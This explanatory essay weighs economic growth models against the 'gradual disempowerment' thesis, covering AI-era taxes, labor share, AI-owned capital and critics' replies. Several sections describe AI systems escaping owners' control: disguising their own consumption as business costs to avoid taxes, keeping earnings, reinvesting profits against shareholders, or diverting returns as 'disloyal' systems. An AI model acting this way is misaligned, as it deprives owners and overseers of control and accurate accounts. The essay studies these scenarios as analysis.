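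If some owners keep saving more or earning higher returns than others, a flat consumption tax lets them end up with nearly all the capital, no matter how equal everyone's consumption becomes. Trammell and Patel care about this because they think ownership brings political power. They also doubt that a government could commit to a constant rate, since rich people might postpone their spending until a friendlier government lowered the tax.

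Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, gives another reason to tax capital even when theory favors taxing consumption. Most countries already tax capital, and he argues that these taxes help people see the economic system as legitimate. That benefit could outweigh the lost investment, particularly if a few AI owners became enormously rich. He also doubts that a large basic income would be enough for people who lost their careers, and suggests using consumption tax revenue to subsidize work they find meaningful.

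### Taxing capital income or slowing automation

A government could instead try to protect wages by slowing automation. Bond and Kremens find that taxing capital income and redistributing it does better.

In the earlier example, where owners' wealth grew 5% a year and a worker's savings of 100 grew 3%, she needed 2 more to keep up. Slower automation might provide that by keeping her wage up, but the economy would lose what the extra machines would have produced. A transfer can provide it without slowing automation. A tax of a tenth on everyone's gains would also narrow the gap, by reducing her growth rate to 2.7% and the owners' to 4.5%, so she would need only 1.8.

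A proportional tax on profits also does not change a firm's choice between workers and machines, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows. A firm that makes a profit of 100 with workers or 110 with machines would keep 80 or 88 after a 20% tax, so it would still choose machines. A fixed charge of 15 for using the machines would reverse the choice. In the paper's model, this is a weakness of the profit tax, because firms automate more than they should and the tax does not stop them.

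The case for letting automation continue depends on the transfers reaching workers. If governments fail to tax capital or share the revenue, slower automation might serve workers better. Korinek and Lockwood describe related work in which steering technology towards helping workers makes sense when redistribution is costly. But steering stops working once labor has lost most of its value.

### Taxing capital that AI systems own

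Consumption taxes also fail if hardly any output goes to human consumption. This could happen if the owners are so rich that they reinvest almost everything, or if AI systems own the capital and spend its income on their own goals. Korinek and Lockwood model an extreme case in which an AI entity owns everything and people live entirely on what the government takes from it. In the earlier formula, the labor share and the human share of wealth are then both zero, so people have no income before transfers.

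The government then has to trade revenue now against revenue later, because capital it taxes away stops growing for the AI entity. Suppose the entity has 100 units of capital, which grow to 120 by the end of the year after its own spending. A 4% tax on the 120 gives people 4.8 units and leaves 115.2, so revenue grows 15% a year. A 20% tax gives them 24 units but leaves only 96, so revenue shrinks 4% a year and falls below what the 4% tax raises within nine years.

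In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which Korinek and Lockwood put at about 4%. This tax rate doesn't depend on the AI's productivity or goals. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, they have less reason to wait, and the best tax rate rises to about 11% in one example.

Weinzierl asks why an AI system beyond human control would let people tax it. The same question applies when the owners are human. Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier "as long as democracy lasts", because governments would no longer need to reward hard work and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. All these proposals assume a government able and willing to tax. In the models, owners can respond by saving less, and some can move their capital abroad, but they can't replace the government that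 sets the rate.

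## What the gradual disempowerment argument takes from growth models and what it adds

Economists who propose these taxes usually take the government as given, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken people's influence over the state while also ending their wages. They therefore doubt that people could count on the state to replace what they lose in the market. Their argument starts from a result in growth models, but no growth model includes this loss of influence over the state.

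### Seven premises

*Gradual Disempowerment* lists six core claims, which cover the economy, culture and the state all at once. Its economic argument has seven premises, scattered across several chapters:

1. AI can replace nearly all human work. This comes from economics. The paper cites a 2018 chapter by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who contrast machines that take over narrow tasks with technology that replaces workers altogether.
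2. Labor's share of income tends to zero. This is a growth result. The sentence that states it has no citation, but the paper's one economic chart follows a scenario from Korinek and Suh.
3. Households lose buying power unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale. This is a claim about distribution. The paper infers it from the falling labor share and cites nobody for it.
4. AI systems command a growing share of resources and decisions. This is mostly new. The paper cites business books on how AI improves companies' decisions, and a 2016 blog post by Scott Alexander for the idea that some AI systems might own themselves.
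5. Institutions have served people largely because they needed people's work, taxes and cooperation. This comes from political science and history. The paper cites Charles Tilly on the rise of European states, Margaret Levi on governments' reliance on voluntary compliance, and work on rentier states. Extending the idea from states to markets is new.
6. Losses of influence in one domain spread to the others. This is new, and the chapter that argues for it cites no outside work.
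7. The result is effectively irreversible. This is also new. The nearest thing to support is a citation of Steven Feldstein's work on digital repression, for the possibility that AI could let a state stop protests before they start.

The chart, which plots a rise and collapse in wages, assumes that human work has a maximum complexity. Nottingham hoped at first that people could keep inventing more complex work, but quotes a counterargument that new jobs only recombine old mental steps, so a machine that can do all the steps can do the new jobs too. Prompt engineering, for example, combines steps such as deciding what you want, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. The chart supports only the claims about work and wages, so someone could accept it and still expect people to own every machine.

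A falling labor share doesn't by itself mean that people lose buying power. People who own little do, but the single household in Korinek and Suh's model gains from full automation because it owns all the capital. The milder version of Kulveit and colleagues' thesis doesn't depend on a loss of buying power. In that version, people stay rich through capital income or government payments but still lose influence.

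### What an AI share of GDP would measure

Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking an "AI share of GDP", separate from the shares of labor and capital. Growiec and colleagues' framework includes such a share, dividing income among physical capital, human thinking and AI software. Once AI can do all the thinking, the shares that go to human work and to AI software both fall to zero. Software can run on any suitable computer, so it stops being scarce, and nearly all income goes to the chips and robots it runs on. The AI share might therefore rise sharply for a while and then fall to zero, even though AI was doing all the work.

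A low AI share of GDP therefore wouldn't be reassuring. It would mean that AI software was cheap relative to hardware, but we still wouldn't know who or what controlled the hardware.

Consumer spending's share of output is also hard to interpret. It is about 70% in the US, and Kulveit and colleagues fear an economy that mostly builds computing infrastructure instead. But in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, people consume less than half of output even though they own everything, because they reinvest the rest. Kulveit and colleagues also list two measures that track the loss of human influence more directly, the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems and the amount of money AI systems spend without supervision.

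### A falling labor share is enough

The gradual disempowerment argument doesn't depend on explosive growth. In Restrepo's model the labor share goes to zero while the economy grows at a steady rate, and Mookherjee and Ray get the same result without any technical progress. Firms in such an economy would still stop needing workers, and governments would lose the taxes that workers pay. Kulveit and colleagues also think humans could lose influence through many small changes in the technology, with no single breakthrough.

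Explosive growth would also not be enough to support the gradual disempowerment argument. In the special case where growth explodes but labor keeps half of income, firms and governments would still depend on people.

"Gradual" describes the mechanism more than the speed. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's estimate that the process could take five to ten years, and adds that the point of no return could come sooner.

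Growth does strengthen the argument in one place, because the faster AI makes economies grow, the further a country that restricts it falls behind. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. If two countries start out the same size and the one that restricts AI grows 1% a year while the other grows 2%, the second economy is 10% larger after ten years. If the rates are 5% and 30%, it is more than eight times as large. Voters might accept being 10% poorer than their neighbors to keep their jobs and influence, but a government whose rival has eight times its resources also has to worry about its security.

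### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Growth also determines whether people who lose influence get poorer. Suppose the human share of income starts at 100% and falls by a tenth of its current level every year. If output grows 30% a year, total human income still rises 17% a year, because 1.30 × 0.90 = 1.17. With slower growth, the same loss of share makes people poorer:

| Yearly growth of output | Yearly change in human income | Human income after ten years | Human share after ten years |
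|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −8.2% | 0.43 times the original | 35% |
| 10% | −1% | 0.90 times the original | 35% |
| 30% | +17% | 4.8 times the original | 35% |

The last row shows relative disempowerment in terms of income, because people have almost five times as much as before but a little over a third of the total. In the first row they also lose more than half their income, which moves them towards absolute disempowerment, though most people could still afford to eat after losing half of a high income. These figures are totals for humanity, so someone with no capital and no transfers could starve in any of the three economies.

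Kulveit and colleagues mean more by relative disempowerment than a smaller share of income. They describe markets that increasingly serve AI activity, including, at the extreme, calculations that no human understands, done for purposes that no human has. They consider this an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because people could no longer decide what most resources are for. This is a value judgment that can't be tested with a growth model. Someone who cares only about how well people live might be content for humans to receive 35% of a much larger economy.

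*Gradual Disempowerment* also warns that prosperity could hide the change, as it would in the 30% economy. A government that watched only incomes would see people getting richer every year and would have no warning until growth slowed. If growth dropped to 2% after ten years and the human share kept falling at the same pace, human income would start to shrink by 8% a year. By then, people would control only a third of the economy's income.

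The growth models don't explain why the human share would fall by a tenth each year. Once wages are gone, human income comes from capital. In an economy growing 30% a year, the human share falls that fast only if human-owned capital grows 17% a year while capital owned by AI systems grows faster than 30%. When all owners earn the same return and save in the same way, their shares stay fixed. Human-owned capital might grow more slowly because people earn lower returns than AI systems, spend more of what they earn, lose property to theft or confiscation, or hand it over voluntarily.

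### Land, energy and materials

Kulveit and colleagues need a further claim to get from relative to absolute disempowerment in a fast-growing economy. They argue that AI systems might outbid people for scarce resources such as land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as total output rises.

Growth doesn't protect people's access to land, because the supply of land is fixed and its price rises with the incomes of everyone bidding for it. If people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their income on land, people's share of the land equals their share of income. After 30 years in the 30% economy, human income would buy 111 times as much output in general as it did at the start, but it would be only 4% of total income, so people could afford only 4% of the land.

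People could respond by spending more of their income on land, since they would have plenty of everything else. If they spent half their income on it and AI systems spent 5% of theirs, people would keep 31% of the land. If AI systems also spent half, people's share would fall back to 4%. So absolute disempowerment requires more than a small human share of income. AI systems must also spend heavily on the same resources, and people must have no way to get by with less of them, such as growing more food on each acre.

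Natural resources account for so little of world income today that the pressure would probably be weak at first. It would grow if resources became the main limit on building more machines. A law reserving some land that AI systems couldn't buy would also prevent this outcome, for as long as someone enforced it.

Kulveit and colleagues add that markets might stop supplying goods that only people want, because the human part of the economy would be too small to matter. This is less convincing while human income is rising. A bakery that covers its costs can stay open even if the market for chips is larger. It closes if chipmakers bid up the price of its electricity and its site, but that is the same competition for resources described earlier.

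Cheap AI labor could also push wages below subsistence while the economy booms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an economy that can add AI workers much faster than it can build factories and infrastructure, and that might still grow 25% a year or more. Suppose output depends equally on workers and physical resources, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI multiplies the number of workers by 100 while resources stay fixed, output rises tenfold, which takes a little over ten years at 25% growth, and each worker's wage falls by 90%.

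In this example, the owners of the resources become ten times richer. If those owners are human, people who live on wages become destitute while others become extremely wealthy. Humanity as a whole is disempowered in absolute terms only if people also lose the resources.

Korinek and Stiglitz had already combined these two steps in their 2018 chapter. As Kulveit and colleagues summarize, competition from rapidly multiplying AI could make basic necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property rights. So the most alarming part of the disempowerment thesis has a clear precedent in economics.

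### How much is repackaged

The gradual disempowerment thesis's claims about work and the labor share come from growth economics, so the charge that it only repackages that field is right about its starting point. The absolute version of the thesis draws heavily on a 2018 chapter by Korinek and Stiglitz. Kulveit and colleagues say their argument generalizes earlier work that looked at the economy and culture separately, and they cite that chapter as the example for the economy.

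Beyond its economics, "Gradual Disempowerment" offers an account of why markets and governments have treated people tolerably well. Workers can strike, consumers can take their money elsewhere, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these forms of pressure work because somebody needs the people who apply them. In a growth model, the labor share is the share of income that goes to workers. In the disempowerment argument, it is also a rough sign of how much leverage workers have, and a transfer that replaces their wages doesn't replace that leverage.

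In Korinek and Lockwood's models, a tax on consumption or capital gives people an income after their wages disappear. Kulveit and colleagues think this shifts the burden onto the state. People would depend on the government for their income, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Economists can treat the tax rate as a policy choice, but the disempowerment argument is partly about who makes that choice.

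The paper's explanation of how AI could harm people without disobeying them would be lost too. Even if each company's AI system did exactly what the company wanted, competition could still push every company to leave people out of its decisions. The economist Tyler Cowen overlooks this in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), where he objects that the paper has no serious model of AI systems colluding against people. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, yet societies rarely unite to exploit individuals. He expects rivalry among AI systems to protect people in a similar way.

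Zvi replies that competition rather than collusion drives the handover, because companies and governments that keep people in charge lose to those that don't. This answers Cowen's point about collusion, but not his question about why people wouldn't go on owning the AI systems. To answer that, Zvi adds a premise he thinks the paper left unstated, that AI systems will increasingly act outside their owners' direct control because autonomy is more efficient.

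Zvi's premise makes the argument clearer and exposes its weakest step. Davidson objects that efficiency may explain why an owner stops supervising a machine, but not why she stops receiving the profits. For example, a fund's clients still own it even though its manager makes decisions they never see.

A scenario that Growiec and colleagues call a dual economy comes closest to modeling this step. People and autonomous AI systems each accumulate physical capital, the AI part of the economy booms, and the human share of capital gradually vanishes. Inequality among people might even fall, because the human part would be relatively stagnant. But the framework doesn't model saving decisions. The different growth rates come from its assumption that people run their own capital mainly with human thinking, helped at most by AI tools. If people let equally capable AI manage their capital, it could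 grow as fast as the capital held by AI systems.

The scenario doesn't independently support the disempowerment thesis either, because Growiec and colleagues cite Kulveit and colleagues for the idea that managers might voluntarily give AI systems authority over their companies' income.

More detailed models cover only the early part of the argument. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how AI could affect US output, wages, the labor share, unemployment and workers' moves between occupations by 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. Results like these can help test whether AI is replacing workers and shrinking labor's share, but not whether AI systems are gaining control of capital or governments are losing interest in their citizens.

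Kulveit's own later criticism of economists somewhat weakens the case for borrowing from growth models. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* argues that economists' models mislead because they assume society's basic structure stays the same. If so, it is fair to ask why anyone should trust them about the labor share. The best answer is that the labor share result needs few assumptions about society. That defense doesn't work for the argument's later premises, which are all about how society's structure would change.

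### Spillovers and spirals

The claim that losses spread between domains has no model behind it, although a simple one shows what it would have to establish. Suppose influence runs from 0 to 100 points in each domain. Every point people lose in the economy costs them *a* points of influence over the state, and every point they lose over the state costs them *b* more points in the economy. An initial economic loss of 10 points then grows to:

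**total economic loss = 10 / (1 − a × b)**

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total loss is about 13 points, so the spillover increases the loss somewhat and then stops. If both are 0.9, the loss is about 53 points. If both are 1 or more, the formula no longer applies and the loss grows until no influence is left. Kulveit and colleagues give good examples of spillovers, such as the tobacco industry using its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. But to show that spillovers are strong enough to produce a spiral, we would have to estimate their size, which examples alone can't do.

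The effects could also have opposite signs. If people who lose their jobs use their votes to win back some economic influence, *b* is negative. With *a* at 0.5 and *b* at −0.5, the original 10-point loss shrinks to 8.

In his main criticism, Jedlička (2026, *Why do we need social singularity?*) argues that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has strong protections for workers, and China's government keeps tight control over how companies use AI, so he doubts that disempowerment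 would be as uniform and global as Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

People might react before advanced AI arrives. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. A prediction of disempowerment could have the opposite effect, by frightening people into preventing it. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social behavior caused by the expectation of advanced AI.

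*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with AI's help, and that everyone would have a very strong reason to act if they were all on the way to losing everything.

Jedlička somewhat overstates how much the paper neglects resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether the state, culture and the economy could keep one another in check. They argue that such checks can backfire, and that AI surveillance and automated forces could make revolt much harder. They also propose remedies, including limits on AI ownership of assets and faster democratic processes. They think resistance will probably fail, and they support this with plausible mechanisms but no estimates.

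He doesn't show that resistance would succeed, either. He offers his historical cases as illustrations rather than forecasts, and he doesn't specify when each social mechanism would prevail. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed uprising could entrench the existing order for decades. His argument weakens the claim that disempowerment is the default outcome. It weakens the claim that disempowerment is irreversible even more, because that claim requires every later attempt at reversal to fail in every country that matters.

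The difference between his examples also supports Kulveit and colleagues' argument. The machine breakers had little lasting effect on employers who could replace them with machines, while the writers could stop work that the studios still needed them to do. If that difference is typical, organized workers have the most power before full automation, and they would need to use it to win protections that last after strikes stop hurting anyone.

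## Whether human owners would keep their capital and direct its use

Davidson expects human owners of capital to receive the income that workers lose. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he asks why competition would ever lead AI systems to own capital themselves. A person who tells her AI systems to make as much money as possible, and never checks on them, can compete with any AI system that works for itself, and she keeps the profits.

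The human share of income could still fall if AI systems kept what they earned or gained legal title to capital. People could also keep their title while AI systems made decisions for them and served them badly, which the human share of income wouldn't show.

### What an AI system could earn

Suppose an AI accountant does work worth $50 an hour on a computer that costs $1 an hour to run. Anyone with the right to use the software can make $49 an hour by starting another copy. As more copies compete for the same work, the price falls until it reaches $1 an hour and new copies are no longer profitable. That dollar pays for the computer, so the AI accountant has nothing left to save. A human accountant, by contrast, can earn far more than her living costs for decades because training a rival takes years.

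If computers are scarce, people who want to run more copies bid up the price of computing. The price of accounting might fall to $30 while the price of an hour of computing rises to $30. The AI accountant still has nothing left over, and the computer's owner gets the gain. Davidson calls this process Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who expected population growth to keep human wages near subsistence. It is closely related to Restrepo's limit on human wages, which also depends on the cost of computing that could do the same work.

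One commenter on Davidson's post objected that the same reasoning would prevent companies from ever growing, since competition should push their revenue down to their costs. Some companies earn more than their costs for a long time because of economies of scale or networks of users, and they invest the difference. Davidson agreed that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes how an advantage could last. AI agents produce data as they work, and the data can make them better at the work, so if a firm gets ahead, its costs may keep falling. A long record of honest dealing might also let one agent charge more than an identical copy with no record.

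If a company owns an AI agent, the extra profit from the agent's work goes to the company's shareholders. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents to send and receive money, but define them as systems that act on behalf of someone else. An agent can therefore handle money without owning it, as a cashier does. AI systems could build up savings only if the law let them keep their pay or nobody stopped them from keeping it. Davidson adds that governments could tax any such pay at more than 50% and give the money to people.

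AI systems that save nothing still use resources. The commenter pointed out that monkeys would be no safer if humans had multiplied until each person could barely survive. Davidson replied that no part of the human economy exists to serve monkeys, while AI systems would run to make money for human owners. Their chips and electricity would then be business costs, like feed for a farmer's horses. But he was worried by the commenter's idea that AI systems might disguise their own consumption as business costs, which would direct part of the economy towards their goals and avoid taxes.

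Korinek has proposed a way to count this spending without deciding whose goals it serves. Economists normally treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that need investment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, treats both as "entities" that supply work and absorb resources to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. Everything the economy produces goes to one or the other:

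**output = resources absorbed by people + resources absorbed by machines**

Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, counted investment as output absorbed by machines and calculated that they absorbed about 18% of US output in 2018. People absorbed 68% as consumption, and most of the rest was government spending, which he counted as shared between the two. The machines owned nothing, so their share of output is little indication of their power.

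### How AI systems could come to own capital

Liability is another reason, separate from competition and AI rights, that lawmakers might give AI systems property. If an AI agent breaks a contract or causes damage, somebody has to pay. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways to arrange this. The law could require every agent to be registered to a person or company that answers for everything it does. But courts rarely hold people liable for actions they couldn't foresee or control, and users are giving agents increasingly general instructions, such as to make a million dollars. The other option is to treat agents somewhat like corporations, which people can sue directly. Each agent would then need assets in its own name for a court to seize.

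Suppose reserves of this kind gave AI systems 0.1% of all capital. Human-owned capital would be 999 times as large. If AI-owned capital grew faster, and both grew continuously, the time until AI systems owned half would be:

**years = ln(999) / difference in growth rates**

The natural logarithm of 999 is about 6.9, so the answer is about 345 years if the difference is 2 percentage points a year and about 35 years if it is 20 points.

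| AI-owned capital grows faster by | Years until AI systems own 10% | Years until they own 50% | Years until they own 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a year | 235 | 345 | 455 |
| 5 points a year | 94 | 138 | 182 |
| 10 points a year | 47 | 69 | 91 |
| 20 points a year | 24 | 35 | 46 |

The starting share matters much less than the growth rates. In the last row, AI systems would reach a half share about 12 years sooner if they started with 1% instead of 0.1%.

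AI systems' capital could grow 20 percentage points a year faster than people's even if the AI systems were no better at investing. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, which grows 18% a year, capital earns 40% a year and people consume 22% of their wealth each year. If an AI system earned the same 40% but spent only 2%, its capital would grow 38% a year. Korinek lists greater patience, along with greater productivity, as a way for machines to accumulate resources within the existing system of property rights. If capital earned only 5% a year, patience alone could not produce a 20-point difference unless people were rapidly spending down their wealth.

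The calculation also treats all people as equally impatient. Suppose that 1% of all capital belongs to families and foundations that spend as little as the AI systems do. Their capital also grows 38% a year, so it stays ten times as large as the AI systems'. The AI share then rises for a few decades but levels off at about 9%. People as a group keep most of the capital, but almost everyone outside those families and foundations ends up with a negligible share. AI systems could reach half only if their capital grew faster than that of the most patient human owners.

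Korinek's framework also allows machines to gain resources outside the law, by outwitting people or by force. His example is the computer virus, which takes over computing power without owning it. He shows that an economy run by machines for machines is possible, even if the machines aren't conscious. This result describes which divisions of resources an economy could sustain, but doesn't predict which one people and machines would reach.

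### The decline of the landed aristocracy

Davidson suggested that people could simply invest in the AI economy, but Kulveit replied that this is hard to do while technology is transforming it. Both Kulveit and Duvenaud noted that landed aristocrats missed out on most of the wealth industry created, and Kulveit cited an essay that explains why.

According to this argument, aristocrats owned the wrong kind of capital. Wealth had mostly been farmland, but the new wealth came from factories, mines and railways. Much of the growth was in new firms, and many of them funded their expansion from profits, so they didn't need to sell shares to outsiders. An index fund today has a similar weakness, because it holds companies that are already large and misses most startups.

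Owners also lose value to people who know more than they do. A landlord who knows that a farm earns 100 a year can charge a rent of nearly 100. If a manufacturer could earn 300 on the same land and the landlord doesn't know it, the landlord might accept a rent of 120, leaving the manufacturer with 180. AI systems that understood new industries better than people did might keep part of the value in the same way. Even if only 1% of human-owned capital passed to AI systems in each round of investment, and none came back, the human share would halve every 69 rounds. Faster growth would make each round shorter.

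The human share of capital doesn't have to shrink towards zero if some of the capital that passes to AI systems returns to people. Suppose 1% of human-owned capital passes to AI systems each year, while taxes return 4% of AI-owned capital to people. The human share then settles at 80%, where the two transfers are equal, because 1% of 80% and 4% of 20% are both 0.8% of all capital.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that industrialists were people, who could legally own factories. If a company owns an AI entrepreneur, the company's shareholders keep the 180. Wealth can pass from humans to AI systems only if those systems already have some way to hold property.

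The comparison with aristocrats is more popular than the evidence on their wealth warrants. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) follows Britain's hereditary peers through probate records, which value a person's wealth at death. It finds that their average wealth did not fall during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, even relative to other people's, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (Bond and Morton, 2024) puts the start after the First World War. The date is uncertain partly because businessmen who received new titles were much richer than the old landed peers, and their wealth masked the older peers' decline between the wars.

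In today's money, the average peer's wealth fell from over £20 million in the early twentieth century to about £5 million, according to The Conversation's *The British aristocracy*. Some of the money was probably hidden rather than lost. The 2022 study cites economist Neil Cummins's estimate that hidden wealth accounts for 20 to 32% of the decline among the richest Britons up to 1992.

This timing suggests that industry did not quickly make landowners irrelevant. Britain had been industrializing for about a century by 1858, and the peers' wealth held up for at least another sixty years. Bond and Morton find no link between that wealth and the price of farmland. They also find that the peers' share of wealth shrank along with the share held by the rich in general, including industrialists. The richest 1% of Britons owned roughly 70% of the country's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in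 the 1980s. War, taxes and postwar politics explain this broad decline better than the aristocrats' failure to buy into new industries. But the records start too late to show what the peers lost to industrialists before 1858, and the study leaves out land tied up in family settlements.

The recovery of peers' estates from the 1980s does resemble relative disempowerment. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* reports that the estates returned to Victorian levels in real terms but not relative to other people's wealth.

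Davidson argues that AI advisers would address the problem of investing in new industries. AI systems could find promising startups for anyone with savings, as venture capitalists now do for their clients. If an aristocrat's stewards and bankers had understood cotton mills as well as the mill owners did, and had worked only for him, he would have charged the right rent or built the mill himself.

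A commenter replied that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in the leading AI companies at the time, even with good advice. Another pointed out that these legal restrictions would exclude AI systems at least as much as people with AI advisers. Restricted access therefore favors well-connected people over others, but it doesn't explain why AI systems would gain on humanity as a whole. Good advisers would close the information gap if they stayed loyal, so the harder problem is how an owner can direct an agent that knows far more than she does.

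### What an owner needs in order to direct an agent

Ownership of capital can become separated from control of it even without AI. In 1932 the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how this had happened in large American companies. Shareholders were so numerous and scattered that they could rarely direct the managers, who often owned very little of the company.

Suppose someone has $10,000 in a fund that holds equal stakes in 5,000 companies, so she owns $2 worth of each. If an hour of her attention could raise the value of one company by 10%, she would gain 20 cents. An AI monitor could help her by reading every company's accounts for almost nothing. But she would then depend on the monitor, and she might be no better able to check its work than she was to check the work of the companies' managers.

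In 1986, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart defined ownership in a way that makes her problem clearer. No contract covers every situation, so somebody must have the right to decide what happens in the rest. Grossman and Hart called this the residual right of control and argued that owning an asset means having it. If a company rents out a data center and the lease doesn't mention a new kind of chip, the owner decides whether to install it.

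Hadfield and Koh point out that instructions to an AI system are incomplete in the same way, because its designers can't describe every situation or say exactly what they would want in each. When an AI system runs a company, the law may give the owners the right to fill these gaps, but in practice the AI system fills them, perhaps thousands of times a day. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI work to be too fast, extensive and complex for people to supervise closely.

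To stay in control, an owner needs to be able to find out what the AI system has done, judge whether it was good for her, and stop or replace the system. She doesn't have to approve every decision. A homeowner who doesn't know how to build a roof can still see that hers leaks and replace the builder. But replacing an AI system changes very little if every available replacement is a copy of the same model. The owner's judgment could also fail if the system shapes what she wants, or if the damage takes decades to appear.

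Shareholders have fewer powers than someone who owns a machine outright, because managers and boards normally decide how much of a company's profit to pay out. A shareholder who receives no dividends can sell her shares, but people as a group can only consume what companies pay out. Suppose that, in the economy that grows 18% a year, AI managers ran every company and reinvested all profits. Growth would rise to 40%. People would own all the capital and their recorded wealth would grow faster than before, but they would consume nothing.

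Shareholders would presumably notice and vote to replace the managers. How well that worked would depend on company law, the courts and whether the replacements behaved differently. Making this work would be even harder in Growiec and colleagues' scenario, in which human managers voluntarily give an AI system authority over a company's income.

Kulveit's example of ownership without control is Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its predecessors collected customs for medieval kings who could set the rates and spend the money. It still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or how the money is spent. A commenter replied that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed after resisting their parliaments, James II was overthrown, and later kings gave way partly because they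 knew what had happened to the others. On this view, the closest parallel is AI systems seizing some countries by force and others then surrendering peacefully. The commenter is right about how the kings lost power, but Kulveit's example still shows that legal forms can survive for centuries after control has moved elsewhere.

### A model in which owners receive nothing

In most of these examples, an AI system or its managers decide to treat the owners badly. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how owners could lose everything but their legal title without any such decision. In its model, people own all the firms and all the electricity, and they can unplug any machine. Each machine's software divides the machine's output between new machines and goods for people, and the machine copies this software onto every new machine it builds.

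Suppose the supply of electricity is fixed, machines last one year, and total output is 20 times the square root of the number of machines. People receive the most when there are 100 machines. Output is then 200, of which 100 replaces the old machines one for one and 100 goes to people.

Now suppose a copying error creates a machine that builds 1.02 successors and slightly fewer goods for people. Its descendants double every 35 years and gradually crowd out the other machines. Later errors that shift more production from goods to successors spread even faster. The economy eventually has 400 machines that produce 400 units a year, twice the original output. People own all of this output but consume none of it, because it all goes into replacing the machines.

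If buyers could read the software perfectly, the market would prevent this. A machine that built too many machines would sell for a low price, firms would give it little electricity, and its descendants would die out. But Ely and Szentes prove that if buyers see only a noisy signal of how many machines each machine has built, some errors are small enough to spread, however accurate the signal is. A smaller error gives a machine a smaller advantage, but it also makes the machine harder to tell apart from the others, and the market's ability to contain the error shrinks faster than the advantage does.

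This result depends heavily on how the model assumes machines reproduce. People in the model can't change the software, and new machines copy it from older machines instead of from a trusted original. Real companies could reinstall the original every year, which would stop errors from accumulating. Governments could also step in when they saw consumption falling. So the model is weak evidence that this collapse would happen, but it refutes the idea that human ownership and an off switch are always enough to keep an economy serving people.

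The standard economic theorem that competitive markets lead to Pareto efficient outcomes fails in Ely and Szentes's model when information is imperfect. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, asks what conditions the theorem would need if people delegated decisions to AI systems and the welfare of some of those systems counted. These conditions involve institutions that verify what AI systems do. Perrier's result reduces to the original theorem when AI systems have little autonomy.

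### Whether the loss depends on misalignment

Davidson could accept all of this and still attribute the trouble to misaligned AI. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or leave a small group of people in power. His rough guess is that a future in which all humans lose power despite alignment being solved is one-tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

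Part of the disagreement is about what alignment means. Kulveit calls an AI system aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves of, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't terrible. He argues that companies and states would align their AI systems with the institution's interests, which can differ from those of the people nominally in charge. An AI manager that reinvests every dollar may serve its company perfectly while the shareholders get nothing. Davidson asks why the people nominally in charge wouldn't foresee this and change the system's goals. That is a good question when a founder holds most of the votes, but it has less force when millions of people each own $2 of the company.

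The degree of misalignment also matters. Davidson thinks AI systems that never seek power but still don't fully serve people are a distinctive case, though he doubts they would stay that way for long. Companies could have millions of AI systems research alignment at more than 100 times human speed, and he expects these systems to be either aligned enough to make steady progress or so misaligned that the danger becomes an ordinary AI takeover. This assumes that people could tell whether the research had succeeded, but in Ely and Szentes's model, the errors that spread are those too small for the market to catch.

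Another author of the disempowerment paper argued in the comments that people might have a solution to alignment and not use it, because safe systems could perform much worse. Here is how that could happen. A loyal AI system earns its owner 30% a year. A more capable one earns 40% but diverts 5 points to its own purposes, so the owner gets 35%. She does better with the disloyal system, even if she knows exactly what it takes. Suppose every owner makes the same choice, and both the owners and the AI systems reinvest everything:

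| Years | Owner's wealth with the loyal system | Owner's wealth with the disloyal system | Human share of capital if everyone uses the disloyal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 14 | 20 | 70% |
| 20 | 190 | 404 | 48% |

After 20 years, each owner is more than twice as rich as she would have been with the loyal system, but people together own less than half of the capital. The AI systems in this example don't deceive anyone or seize anything. Davidson's attempt to strengthen the disempowerment argument goes much further, with AI systems that keep over 99% of the value they create because people can't compete without them.

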